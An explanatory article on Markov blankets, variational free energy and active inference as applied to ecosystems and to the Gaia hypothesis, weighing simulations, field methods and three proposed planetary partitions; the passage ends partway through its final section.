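# Markov blankets and active inference applied to ecosystems and the biosphere

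## Markov blankets, active inference and the Gaia hypothesis

Several researchers in theoretical biology argue that the living Earth has a statistical boundary, called a Markov blanket, and that the life inside it behaves as if it predicted how much sunlight reaches the planet's surface. *Future climates* (2020) formalized the idea, with the biosphere's metabolic rates inside the boundary and solar radiation at the surface outside it. Rubin, Heins and colleagues (2026), in *An elementary form of agency at planetary-scale*, then simulated it with a small climate model. In their simulation, the planet's biomass follows changes in net incoming sunlight, which they interpret as a simple kind of agency. This work applies Markov blankets, a tool from statistics, and active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, to the Gaia hypothesis, the 1970s proposal that life helps keep the Earth habitable.

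### Conditional independence and Pearl's blanket

Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. They are conditionally independent, given a third, if this holds for anyone who already knows the third. In symbols, A and B are conditionally independent given C when

p(A, B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C),

where the upright bar means "given". Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, express the same condition in words: to someone who knows C, learning A adds nothing about B.

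The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 while working with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. A Markov blanket of a variable is any set of other variables that makes it conditionally independent of everything else in the diagram. Adding a variable to a blanket gives another blanket, so the smallest one is usually the one of interest. It normally consists of the variable's parents (its direct causes), its children (its direct effects) and its co-parents (the other direct causes of those effects).

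A lake makes a convenient example. Suppose that nutrients feed algae, that zooplankton (small drifting animals) graze on the algae, that fish eat the zooplankton, and that people catch the fish:

nutrients → algae → zooplankton → fish ← fishing

The Markov blanket of zooplankton consists of algae, fish and fishing. Across many lakes, nutrients and zooplankton will rise and fall together. This association disappears among lakes with the same amount of algae, because in this diagram nutrients affect zooplankton only through algae.

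Fishing belongs to the Markov blanket of zooplankton even though no arrow joins the two. Suppose that, among lakes with the same amount of algae, half have abundant zooplankton and half have heavy fishing, independently of each other, and that fish are plentiful only where zooplankton are abundant and fishing is light. If a surveyor finds few fish in a lake, three equally likely combinations remain, and only one includes abundant zooplankton, so the chance of abundant zooplankton is one in three. If the surveyor then learns that fishing is light, the chance drops to zero, because a lack of food is the only remaining explanation for the missing fish. If fishing is heavy, the chance rises to one in two. Fishing therefore carries information about zooplankton once the surveyor knows about the fish, so the blanket has to include it.

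This blanket is a boundary in state space, the abstract space of all the values that a system's variables can take, rather than a physical surface. Algae and zooplankton drift in the same water, and the decisions that set the level of fishing may be made in a town some distance away. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about blankets in general. A blanket sometimes coincides with a boundary in ordinary space, as at the wall of a cell.

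The blanket also depends on the diagram. If nutrient pollution kills fish directly, by using up the oxygen in the water, then a new arrow runs from nutrients to fish. Nutrients become a co-parent of fish and join the blanket of zooplankton, although the zooplankton themselves have not changed. Ecologists already use blankets to choose which measurements matter, which doesn't require treating the blanket as a real boundary. *Fish ecotyping based on machine learning and inferred network analysis*, for instance, combines chemical, physical and ecological data in one network and uses a Markov blanket to pick out the variables most relevant to fish diversity.

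### Friston's four kinds of state

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, put Markov blankets to a more ambitious use, marking off a thing, such as a cell or an animal, from its surroundings. Pearl's blanket helps someone reason with a model. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021) distinguishes the two uses as Pearl blankets and Friston blankets.

Friston's version deals with systems that change over time. It first partitions a system's variables into four groups. Internal states (μ) lie inside the blanket, external states (η) lie outside it, and sensory states (s) and active states (a) make up the blanket itself. Four equations of motion in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) specify which states may depend on which, and Rubin and colleagues use the same four equations for the planet.

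| States | Equation of motion | No direct influence from |
|---|---|---|
| External (η) | dη/dt = f_η(η, s, a) + ω_η | internal states |
| Sensory (s) | ds/dt = f_s(η, s, a) + ω_s | internal states |
| Active (a) | da/dt = f_a(s, a, μ) + ω_a | external states |
| Internal (μ) | dμ/dt = f_μ(s, a, μ) + ω_μ | external states |

The left side of each equation is a rate of change. The function f is a fixed rule whose output depends only on the terms in its brackets. The ω terms are random fluctuations, independent of one another. Friston and colleagues use a single-celled organism as an illustration. The internal states are those of the cell's interior, the sensory states are those of the membrane, and the active states are those of the protein filaments just beneath the membrane, which push it around.

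The equations allow sensory states to influence external states directly and active states to influence internal ones, even though the names "sensory" and "active" suggest eyes and muscles. They rule out only the influences in the right-hand column of the table. Researchers call this pattern of missing influences sparse coupling. Ramstead and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing informally that if everything affected everything else, as in a gas, nobody could distinguish one thing from the things around it.

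The equations, however, describe which variables directly influence which others, whereas a Markov blanket is defined by conditional independence, a property of probabilities. Inferring conditional independence from the absence of direct influence requires a proof, which has its own conditions.

A thing defined by conditional independence also needs a probability distribution that lasts. Friston and colleagues observe that if the probabilities kept changing, the thing might exist only for an instant. They therefore look for a steady state, in which the system's states change but the probabilities of those states stay constant. A lake's temperature varies from day to day and year to year, but the lake is in a steady state if it spends the same share of time at each temperature in one long stretch of record as in the next. Living systems need a non-equilibrium steady state, in which energy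 flows through the system and the changes have a preferred direction. For example, predator and prey numbers can cycle in one direction, with prey increasing, then predators increasing, then prey falling.

In a steady state with a Markov blanket, the joint distribution splits into separate factors for the inside and the outside:

p(μ, η, b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b) × p(b),

where b stands for the sensory and active states together. Ramstead and colleagues concede that assuming a steady state narrows the range of systems the theory covers, and that the size of the loss is still in dispute. Another version of the theory avoids the assumption by considering whole histories: the internal and external histories must be independent, given the full history of the blanket.

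Internal and external states are independent once the blanket state is fixed, but both depend on the blanket, so they can vary together as it changes. Each blanket state has a most likely internal state and a most likely external state. A synchronisation map is a function that takes that internal state to that external state. A researcher who has found one can estimate the external state from the internal state alone. No such function exists if two blanket states share the same most likely internal state but have different most likely external states, because the internal state then doesn't determine which external state to expect.

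### Variational free energy and active inference

The free energy principle is Friston's claim that anything that persists and has a Markov blanket can be described as inferring what lies outside it. The principle pairs each internal state with a probability distribution over external states, written q(η), which its proponents call a "belief". Ramstead and colleagues say they mean the word only in this statistical sense, so in their vocabulary a thing can have beliefs without having thoughts.

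A good belief should fit the sensory evidence. One standard of fit is surprise, defined as −ln p(s), which is large when a sensory state is improbable under a model of its causes. Working out p(s) means adding up the probability of that sensory state over every possible external state, and *Unveiling the Aha! moment*, which models sudden insight in people, points out that for most practical problems the sum is too long to compute. Variational free energy is a substitute that can be computed. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* gives it in a compact form, which in the notation used here becomes

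F = D[q(η) ‖ p(η | s)] − ln p(s).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average, under q, of ln q(η) − ln p(η | s). It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so F is never smaller than the surprise. F also equals the average, under q, of ln q(η) − ln p(η, s). Modellers use this second form because they can evaluate it without first finding p(s).

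An example with two external states illustrates the formula. A lizard sits in a spot that is either sunlit or shaded, and its skin is either warm or cold. Under the model, the spot is sunlit with probability 0.8, and the skin is warm with probability 0.9 in the sun and 0.4 in the shade. The overall probability of warm skin is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and that of cold skin is 0.2. By Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of evidence, the probability that the spot is sunlit is (0.8 × 0.1) / 0.2 = 0.4 if the skin is cold and (0.8 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.9 if it is warm.

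| Skin | Belief that the spot is sunlit | Divergence | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.61 | 1.94 |
| Cold | 0.4 | 0 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Warm | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Warm | 0.9 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

At first the lizard's skin is cold, but it still believes that sun is more likely than not. Revising this belief to 0.4 removes the divergence, though the surprise remains because cold skin is unusual for this lizard whatever it infers. The lizard then moves to another spot and its skin warms. The surprise falls sharply, and a second revision of the belief lowers the free energy to 0.22. Active inference describes a system as reducing free energy both by updating its internal states and by acting. Kirchhoff and colleagues identify the updating with perception.

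The model's figure of 0.8 for sunlit spots describes where the lizard usually sits, and it also serves as the lizard's preference, because the lizard acts to restore its usual conditions. Ramstead and colleagues treat steady-state probabilities in general this way, as preferences that a system looks as if it were trying to satisfy. This is harmless for a lizard, since there is independent evidence that lizards seek warmth, but it is a larger assumption for a planet, because any temperature that the Earth has held for a long time would count by definition as one it prefers.

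Variational free energy differs from the free energy of physics, which measures the energy available to do work. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025), written from the physicists' side, warns against confusing the two. One reason Friston and colleagues give for the distinction is that the entropy in their formula measures uncertainty in the belief about external states, and usually rises when the disorder of the internal states falls. The confusion also appears in the literature on Gaia. *Resurrecting Gaia* (Montgomery and Hipólito, 2023) describes free energy as the energy left over after the useful energy in a system is set aside, which matches neither the physical quantity nor Friston's.

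Much of the principle's generality comes from its definitions. Friston and colleagues stipulate that the most likely internal state encodes the correct distribution over external states, given the sensory ones, so the divergence in their exact version is zero by construction. They call the principle almost tautological and compare it with the principle of least action in mechanics, which by itself could not be refuted by any experiment. A model of a particular organism, with particular variables, can still be wrong. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), an engineering treatment, likewise presents inference as an additional interpretation placed on the dynamics. Friston and colleagues also say that the straightforward form of the theory requires both the internal and the active variables to outnumber the sensory ones, which excludes a model with one variable in each role.

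### The Gaia hypothesis

The planetary application starts from the old puzzle of why the early Earth was not frozen. Between about 4 and 2.5 billion years ago, the Sun was 20 to 30 per cent fainter than today. Rubin and colleagues cite calculations that a lifeless Earth with today's greenhouse gases would have had frozen oceans until about one billion years ago, with glaciers reaching the Equator. Yet sedimentary rocks point to liquid water 3.8 billion years ago, and ancient zircon crystals suggest oceans as early as 4.4 billion years ago. They also cite a review of the geological evidence that puts the surface temperature between 0 and 40 °C over the past four billion years. One mainly biological explanation is that microbes warmed the early Earth by producing methane and other greenhouse gases, and that living things helped to remove such gases and make the planet more reflective as the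 Sun brightened. Chemistry without life also accounts for some of the stability, because rocks weather faster in a warm climate and weathering takes carbon dioxide out of the air. A steady climate is therefore weak evidence of regulation by life, and the climate was not perfectly steady, since the record includes extreme glaciations.

In 1965, while searching for ways to detect life on other planets, the chemist James Lovelock proposed that an inhabited planet could be identified by an atmosphere far from chemical equilibrium. He and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed this idea into the Gaia hypothesis, published in 1974, which holds that life and its surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. Lovelock described the biosphere as "a complex cybernetic system" that can keep its internal environment stable to its own advantage by controlling surface temperature, the composition of the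 air and the acidity of the oceans, among other things. Critics objected that this attributed a purpose to the planet.

Lovelock and Andrew Watson answered with Daisyworld, a simulated planet on which only black and white daisies grow. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, while white daisies reflect it and cool theirs. When the sun is faint, black daisies grow better because they are warmer, and they warm the planet as they spread. As the sun brightens, white daisies take over and cool it. The temperature stays in a range that suits daisies, though no daisy aims for this. Montgomery and Hipólito report that later models reproduced the regulation from ordinary competition among the daisies and extended it to nutrient recycling. Daisyworld shows that self-regulation without foresight is possible. It gives little evidence of how common such regulation is, because Watson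 and Lovelock chose a trait, colour, that both benefits the individual plant and steadies the planet, and many traits of real organisms don't do both.

Evolutionary biologists raised a more fundamental objection, that ordinary natural selection cannot have shaped the Earth into a good regulator. Selection acts on populations whose members vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, and planets have no offspring. In reply, Montgomery and Hipólito point to mathematical work that extends the theory of selection to entities that persist without reproducing. Rubin and colleagues refer to "selection by survival alone", in which arrangements of life and climate that undermine themselves break down while stable ones last, so eventually a stable one remains. This could explain why an old biosphere is stable, but it is much weaker than selection among organisms, which builds complex adaptations from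 small improvements over many generations.

In active inference, Friston and colleagues assume that a thing exists and ask what it must do, so their argument does not require a population of planets for selection to act on. Rubin and colleagues call survival-based selection a bottom-up account of Gaia and their own a top-down one, and regard the two as complementary. Even if the biosphere turns out to have the required boundary and steady state, the top-down account does not explain how its regulation arose.

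Earth scientists now accept much of what Lovelock and Margulis proposed, in a looser form. The Amsterdam Declaration of 2001, from a large conference on global change, stated that the Earth system "behaves as a single, self-regulating system". It is still unclear how much of the regulation life performs, and by what means. Lucht, Richardson and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Unresolved* (July 2026) and concluded that science has no sufficiently complete theory of the biosphere's role, a century after the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky posed the problem. They attribute this mainly to the field's focus on physics and chemistry, whose basic laws are known, rather than ecology, where general laws are harder to find. Current Earth system models include vegetation and the carbon cycle but leave out most of what happens among species within ecosystems, and research on biodiversity has few links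 to research on how the planet functions.

Lucht and colleagues think the biosphere counts as one entity because all life shares genes and an evolutionary history. But they divide it into two coupled parts, one on land and one in the ocean, because the land part influences planetary conditions more directly and over shorter periods. This division is a difficulty for any model that represents all life by a single number, as Rubin and colleagues' basic model does.

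### The steps of the argument

The case for an inferring biosphere has five steps, and each can fail separately.

1. Draw a partition. The researcher chooses variables for life, climate and sunlight and decides which are internal, external, sensory and active.
2. Show independence. To anyone who knows the blanket, the internal and external variables must carry no further information about each other.
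3. Show a steady state. The probabilities have to hold constant over the period in question, even though the Sun slowly brightens.
4. Find a synchronisation map, so that the most likely internal state indicates the most likely external one.
5. Call the result inference or agency. Someone could accept the first four steps and still deny that a biosphere which tracks sunlight infers anything, so this last step needs an argument of its own.

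## From cells to ecosystems: blankets within blankets and changing membership

Choosing a partition is fairly easy for a cell, because a membrane separates its inside from its outside, but an ecosystem has no membrane. Researchers who apply the free energy principle to ecosystems usually build up to them level by level, with cells that have blankets making up organs that have blankets, organs making up organisms, and organisms making up communities. Kirchhoff and colleagues take this series from DNA up to social groups and ecosystems, and they hold that every system in it has its own Markov blanket.

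### Blankets within blankets

Ramstead, Constant and colleagues (2019), in *Variational ecology and the physics of sentient systems*, describe a procedure for moving from one level to the next:

1. Record in a table, called an adjacency matrix, which variables directly influence which.
2. Choose a few tightly coupled variables as internal states and read their blanket off the table, as in Pearl's diagrams.
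3. Set this group aside and repeat with the remaining variables until every variable belongs to a group.
4. Summarise each group by a few slowly changing combinations of its blanket variables. The internal variables drop out, because they affect other groups only through the blanket.
5. Treat these summaries as the variables of the next level, and start again.

In a pond, the variables at the lowest level might include each fish's hormone levels and gut contents. One level up, each fish would reduce to a few numbers describing how it feeds and moves, and the procedure would then sort the fish and other animals into larger groups.

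The person running the procedure chooses how many internal variables each group should have, or how strong a coupling must be to count. The procedure will also sort a table of random influences into groups, so its groups are not evidence that ecosystems come in natural units. Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that the physical makeup of the boundaries becomes less and less clear at larger scales.

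Kirchhoff and colleagues support the series by arguing that because people can tell the organs of a body apart, each organ must have a blanket. But being able to tell two ecosystems apart does not show that each has a blanket. A forest is easy to tell from the meadow beside it, but deer, seeds and water pass between the two, and the state of one may still carry information about the other after an observer has measured everything along the edge.

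They also argue that a blanket need not follow an organism's skin or keep the same form. The water boatman, an insect, breathes underwater from air bubbles that it traps with tiny hairs, and they count the bubbles as part of its blanket. Most of a caterpillar's body breaks down into undifferentiated cells before it becomes a butterfly, so they follow the philosopher Andy Clark in treating the whole life cycle as the thing that persists. An ecosystem would need this flexibility, but the flexibility also makes a wrongly drawn boundary harder to recognise.

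### Simulations of self-assembly

Kirchhoff and colleagues ran no simulations for their 2018 article, and they say in it that they had not shown that nested blankets arise by themselves. The evidence comes from other work, beginning with a simulation that Friston published in 2013. *A Multi-scale View of the Emergent Complexity of Life*, by Hesp, Ramstead and colleagues, describes it in detail. Friston simulated 128 molecules, each with a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" states, and let each molecule affect only those nearby. The molecules first pushed one another apart and then settled into a dense clump in which they kept moving. Friston recorded which molecules influenced which over 256 seconds and used this to find a blanket. The internal molecules were in the densest part of the clump, with active molecules around them and sensory molecules on the outside.

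The electrochemical states of the internal molecules predicted some of the motion of molecules outside the clump. Friston then stopped the internal, active or sensory molecules from affecting the electrochemical states of others, and each time the clump broke up. Hesp and colleagues take this as evidence that the clump had been maintaining itself by a basic form of active inference. But the electrochemical states also govern how the molecules push and pull one another, so interfering with them might well break up the clump whether or not it was performing active inference.

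Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020), in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, simulated the next level up, at which units that already have blankets assemble into a larger unit. They started with 16 identical cells. Each cell could become internal, active or sensory, and had to infer its own type from the chemical signals it received. Every cell began with the same expectations:

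| Type of cell | Signal it releases | Signals it expects from other cells |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | internal | internal and active |
| Active | active | internal, active and sensory |
| Sensory | sensory | active and sensory |

The signals faded with distance. Each cell moved and adjusted its own signal to reduce the difference between the signals it predicted and those it received. The cells ended up arranged with an internal cell in the centre, a ring of active cells around it and sensory cells on the outside. Palacios and colleagues had not specified this layout or the number of cells of each type.

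However, they had specified the roles. The expectations in the table amount to a description of a Markov blanket, in which internal and sensory cells have no direct contact, and the cells arranged themselves in space to fit it. An earlier model of organ growth by Friston and others went further and gave every cell a description of the finished shape. The 2020 simulation shows that cells don't need this description if the pattern of communication is built in. The 16 cells also had no surroundings except one another, so although the internal cells were shielded from the sensory ones, there was nothing outside the group for the whole to be independent of.

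Palacios and colleagues then simulated a group of groups, in principle 256 cells in 16 groups of 16. To save computing time, they simulated only one group in full and assumed the other 15 behaved the same way on average. Each cell now had two sets of expectations, one about its role in its own group and one about its group's role in the larger whole. The cells settled their local roles almost at once but took much longer to agree on their group's role. Some remained uncertain until the last step, when all 16 had inferred that their group was an active one.

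Small random changes to the starting positions made no difference to the single group, but small changes to how fast the signals faded or how readily the cells moved changed the final layout. Palacios and colleagues began their simulations close to the final arrangement and report that cells starting too far from it may never form a bounded structure.

The simulations assume that the cells have these expectations, and Palacios and colleagues suggest that in nature they come from natural selection, through the genes. This is plausible for the cells of one body, which share a genome and survive or die together, but the species of an ecosystem have separate genomes and often compete. Nothing comparable would give a pike, a water lily and a bacterium the same expectations about which of them should shield which, so the simulations provide little evidence about whether communities assemble blankets.

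### What researchers claim for niches and ecosystems

Hesp and colleagues also use a theorem as their guide. According to this theorem, a randomly fluctuating system will act to maintain its own structure if it is ergodic and has a Markov blanket. A system is ergodic if, over a long enough period, the share of time it spends in each state equals the chance of finding it in that state at a random moment. The theorem assumes the blanket exists, so it cannot show that an ecosystem has one. Ergodicity is also a demanding condition for an ecosystem, which never returns to its earlier states once one of its species is globally extinct.

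Apart from the simulations and this theorem, the literature on ecosystems consists of proposals. Many of them concern niche construction, in which organisms alter their surroundings and so change the conditions under which they and other species evolve. Earthworms change the structure and chemistry of soil, for example, and beavers build dams that later generations inherit. *A variational approach to niche construction* (Constant, Ramstead and colleagues, 2018) describes this process as inference in both directions. The equations of motion for a system with a blanket keep the same form when the inside and outside are swapped, so an organism's action on its niche is also the niche's sensing of the organism. On this account, soil "learns" about earthworms as their burrows accumulate.

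The symmetry is mathematically correct, but "learning" here means only that the state of the soil comes to carry information about the worms, just as a footprint in mud carries information about the boot that made it.

Constant and colleagues also use the idea in a dispute among evolutionary biologists. Richard Dawkins objected that most effects of organisms on their surroundings are by-products. A dam helps the beavers that build it, so selection can favour genes for building dams, but the dam's effects on other species don't contribute to that selection. Constant and colleagues reply that by-products, like the effects that selection favours, can bring organisms and surroundings into closer statistical agreement, and so reduce free energy. Their reply would be stronger if they also identified effects that do the opposite, because critics of the theory point out that organisms sometimes change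 their surroundings in ways that lower their own reproductive success.

Ramstead and colleagues propose a blanket for the niche itself. Their main example is a short cut that people have worn across the grass in a park.

| Role | What has this role in the niche | In the park |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | physical surroundings that organisms have altered | the worn path |
| External | regular patterns in the organisms' behaviour | people's habit of cutting the corner |
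| Sensory | the organisms' actions on the niche | footsteps on the grass |
| Active | opportunities for action that the niche offers | the path as an invitation to walk |

The proposal excludes changes that organisms did not cause, such as volcanic eruptions, from the internal states. It has no equations for a particular ecosystem and no field data, and an "opportunity for action" would be hard to measure in the wild.

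The table's partition also conflicts with the idea of nested blankets, because it puts organisms' behaviour outside the niche's blanket, while the series from cells to ecosystems puts organisms inside the ecosystem's blanket. Elsewhere in the same article, Ramstead and colleagues put the members of a group and their paths on the inside, with a blanket separating one niche from another. These are different partitions, and evidence for one would not support the others.

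Some later work is more formal. In *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018) simulated an agent that shapes its niche while the niche shapes its behaviour, and used free energy to measure how well the two fit. *Extended active inference* gives the niche its own free energy, which sets an upper limit on how surprising an organism's actions are under the niche's model. These models describe how organisms and their surroundings come to match, but they take the boundary between them as given.

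### Bayesian networks in ecology

No published study appears to have estimated a blanket of Friston's kind for an ecosystem from field data. Such a study would need repeated measurements inside, outside and on the proposed boundary, followed by a test of conditional independence. Short records would make the test difficult because weak dependence is hard to distinguish from none in a small sample.

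Ecologists do use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of arrows and probabilities like the lake example above. A computer can learn one from data by adding, removing or reversing one arrow at a time and keeping the changes that improve a score of how well the diagram accounts for the observations. *Residence time, native range size, and genome size predict naturalization among angiosperms* applies this method to several hundred flowering plants introduced to Australia, to identify which traits and circumstances are associated with a plant becoming established in the wild. Any such network implies a Pearl blanket for each of its variables.

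Hammond and Smith (2025), in *Bayesian networks for network inference in biology*, reviewed two decades of this work. They trace the method's first use in ecology to a 2010 study of upland birds and report that it has recovered known food webs only weakly. It works best with few variables and high-quality data, particularly from experiments that disturb the system. In one success from cell biology, researchers recovered a known network of interacting proteins from thousands of measurements of single cells, some of them under experimental disturbance, but few ecosystems offer data like these.

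Ordinary Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, but ecosystems have many. For example, more prey leads to more predators, which leads to less prey. Dynamic Bayesian networks avoid the problem by running the arrows from one time to the next, but they need repeated measurements over time. Hammond and Smith add that researchers rarely report false connections, so the method's overall accuracy is unknown.

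### Changing membership

Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide which variables belong inside the blanket. Individual animals are a poor choice, because they die and others replace them. Counts of each species in a fixed place avoid this problem, because a lake's goose count remains a meaningful variable even after every goose has been replaced. But when a goose flies to another lake, one count falls and the other rises, which links an internal variable directly to an external one unless the blanket includes the geese in transit.

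The AI alignment researcher Sam Eisenstat made a more general argument about movement, which Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, published in 2023. It begins with a model of the world whose variables describe small regions of space at particular times. A blanket is a fixed set of these variables. It can surround a thing that stays still or moves along a predictable path, but if the path depends on events, no fixed set contains all of the thing and nothing else. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates this with a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions. A blanket that covers both landing places includes some empty air, and one that covers neither leaves out the grasshopper.

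The same applies to a migrating herd. Suppose a map divides a plain into squares, with one variable for the number of antelope in each square on each day. On the tenth day rain falls in either the east or the west, and the herd follows it. A set of squares that includes both routes will include one with no antelope, while a set that includes neither will lose the herd on the tenth day. Waiting to see where the rain falls doesn't help, because a Markov blanket is a property of the whole probability model, which covers both outcomes. Once everything about the world is known, any set of variables is trivially a blanket.

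John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, replied that a blanket can also consist of derived variables, meaning quantities calculated from the model's original variables. For the herd, these might be its position, the amount of grass within a hundred metres of it and the number of predators nearby. We can calculate all three from the map on any day, wherever the herd has gone. If they make the animals' fat reserves independent of conditions elsewhere on the plain, they form a blanket that moves with the herd.

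Wentworth thought part of Eisenstat's argument still held: anyone who knows which variables form the blanket presumably already knows where the agent is. Demski disagreed. A person can know that the temperature of an animal's skin and the light falling on it belong to a blanket without knowing where the animal is. Similarly, an ecologist can know that a herd's condition depends on the grass around it without knowing which valley the herd is in. But the ecologist still needs a way to recognise a herd on the map, and the blanket doesn't provide one.

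Demski accepted that the original argument had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must correspond neatly to the causes in the underlying model, and he withdrew his endorsement of the argument. He added that without this assumption, derived variables may not have the clear causal relations needed to distinguish inputs from outputs. This matters for Friston's blankets, whose sensory and active states differ only in what directly influences them. The grass around the herd can decrease because the animals eat it, because the rain fails or because the herd walks onto barren ground. In the last case no grass has changed, so it is unclear what has influenced what. If the herd splits in two, "the grass around the herd" no longer has a single value.

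### Detecting a blanket that moves

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, offer a way to find such derived variables automatically. Their algorithm starts from measurements of many small elements, such as particles or points along a fuse, and labels each element at each moment as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. For a single object, it works as follows:

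1. Assume that a few hidden variables summarise the object, a few others the boundary and a few more the environment. The object and the environment can influence each other only through the boundary.
2. Assume that an element's current label determines which of these summaries drives its measurements.
3. Let labels change over time, but forbid a direct change from object to environment or back. An element has to become part of the boundary first.
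4. Estimate the labels from the current guess about the hidden variables, then the hidden variables from the labels, then the rules by which everything changes. Repeat until the estimates settle.
5. Run the whole process several times from different starting points and keep the result with the best score. The score rewards a close fit to the data and penalises complexity.

The last step is needed because even a small system has an enormous number of possible blankets. Beck and Ramstead choose among them by simplicity, and say the free energy principle does not supply this criterion. Their blankets are path-based, so the algorithm does not require a steady state.

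They tested the new algorithm on four simulated systems, including Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging steel ball strikes a row of hanging balls and sends the ball at the far end flying. An older method, which assumes fixed membership, always picked out a single object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the nearly stationary ones as the environment, with balls briefly joining the boundary as they collided. Its next most common labelling made the stationary balls the boundary between a moving ball on the left and one on the right. Both labellings describe the toy reasonably well, so the data did not determine a single partition.

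In the burning fuse, the algorithm labelled the flame as the object, its front and back edges as the boundary, and the burnt and unburnt fuse as the environment. The object label moved along the fuse with the flame and disappeared when the flame went out. Critics had used flames as an example of things without Markov blankets, because their material is always changing. This result counters their example if a blanket's membership can change. But the object's hidden variable tracked the heat released, while the environment's variable tracked the flame's position. The algorithm sometimes produced a less sensible labelling, such as treating the burnt part of the fuse as the object.

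The Lorenz attractor comes from a set of equations that describe a point circling chaotically around one centre and then another. The algorithm labelled this point "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between, so its labels can mark phases of behaviour as well as separate things. In the fourth test, particles assembled themselves into something like a cell. The algorithm could use up to 11 objects and used five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. Several of these are the same part at different stages.

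None of the four tests is an ecosystem. The flame is the closest to a migrating herd, since both consume the landscape they move across, and an ecologist could try the algorithm on a map of animal numbers and grass height. The artificial cell has several interacting parts that exchange some particles, but it has no species, reproduction or death. Annual surveys would also be a problem, because an animal can be inside the system one year and outside it the next, and the algorithm does not allow that change.

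Beck and Ramstead used simplified, linear rules of change and let the labels change independently of the hidden variables. They warn that this version divides systems up sensibly but is unreliable for prediction. It also assumes a blanket from the start, so it would find a best-fitting one even in data from a system without one. To learn whether an ecosystem has a blanket, researchers would have to compare this model with a similar one in which the inside and the outside can influence each other directly, and see which better predicts measurements that were not used to fit either model.

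## Three ways of drawing a blanket around the planet

A blanket around the whole Earth avoids the problem of animals that come and go, because a goose that flies between lakes stays on the planet. But a researcher still has to decide which of the planet's variables are internal, external, sensory and active. The three partitions that have appeared since 2020 all put life on the inside but differ in nearly everything else. In the table, albedo is the share of sunlight that a surface or a planet reflects.

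| Role | *Future climates* (2020) | Montgomery and Hipólito (2023) | Rubin and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | the biosphere's metabolic rates | processes of the whole biosphere, including rock, water and air | total biomass |
| External | solar radiation at the Earth's surface | outer atmosphere, other planets, the Sun, the molten core | net solar radiation at the surface (incoming minus reflected) |
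| Sensory | ocean-driven changes in global temperature | tides, earthquakes, volcanoes, weather, meteor impacts, composition of the air | surface temperature |
| Active | changes in greenhouse effect and albedo | gravity, magnetic field, radiation into space | carbon dioxide in the air |

### Metabolism, sunlight and the slow ocean

In *Future climates*, Sergio Rubin, Thomas Parr, Lancelot Da Costa and Karl Friston arranged the roles along a loop. Sunlight warms the ocean and, through it, the planet. Temperature affects how fast organisms metabolize and grow. Organisms change the greenhouse effect and the planet's albedo, which alter the temperature and the sunlight at the surface. Rubin, Da Costa and Friston used the same partition in *Earth system resilience through planetary active inference* (2021) to explain the Earth's resilience. They wrote that metabolic rates relate "vicariously"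 to sunlight, meaning through the blanket.

The partition works only if albedo means the fraction of sunlight reflected, not the amount. The amount depends directly on how much sunlight arrives, which is an external state, and an active state cannot depend directly on an external state.

Both articles also call the planet's steady state autopoietic, or self-producing. An autopoietic system continually makes its own components, as a cell makes its own membrane. In 2026, Rubin and colleagues used a similar idea to justify treating the atmosphere as part of the boundary, since life has produced and modified it over geological time. That history establishes that life influences the atmosphere, as the partition requires, but not that life and sunlight interact only through the atmosphere and the temperature.

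The ocean matters in the 2020 scheme because it responds slowly to changes in heat. According to Montgomery and Hipólito, who summarise the scheme, metabolism and sunlight influence each other through the ocean's "very slow reaction to thermal fluctuation". Heat spreads downwards by small-scale convection and diffusion, so the ocean goes on warming long after the planet's energy balance has changed, according to Penn State's *The Oceans*. The US National Science Foundation calls this persistence "memory", because tomorrow's ocean temperature will probably be close to today's. The ocean's temperature therefore carries information about past sunlight, with short-term changes smoothed out.

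Rubin, Parr, Da Costa and Friston concluded that the climate can be interpreted as "an anticipatory system", one whose present behaviour depends on a prediction. But a slow response only amounts to memory. A thick stone wall stays warm into the evening because it absorbed heat during the day, and it does so without anticipating the night. An observer can use the wall's temperature, or the ocean's, to make a forecast, but showing that the biosphere itself anticipates anything would require evidence that its metabolism changes before the sunlight does. The formula for beliefs that Rubin and colleagues used in 2026 doesn't provide this evidence, because it pairs the internal state with the external state at the same moment and so estimates the present. An NSF-supported study also found that most of the ocean steadily loses this memory, its year-to-year persistence, in projections for a warming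 world.

### The whole biosphere on the inside

Montgomery and Hipólito define the biosphere as the layer from about 100 miles below the surface, where they say rock meets magma, to about 100 miles above it. It includes all the rock, soil, water and air in that range as well as living things, and they compare the non-living parts to a snail's shell. They draw the boundary this widely because they see life and its surroundings as one interdependent system. They also argue that a blanket can apply at any scale, so they can extend the 2020 scheme.

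Their sensory states are the outside's effects on this layer. The gravity of the Sun and Moon raises tides, convection in the mantle sets off earthquakes and volcanoes, and meteor impacts cause mass extinctions. Their active states are effects in the other direction. The Earth's gravity slightly disturbs the orbits of other bodies, its magnetic field interacts with the stream of particles from the Sun, and its radiation is detectable from billions of kilometres away.

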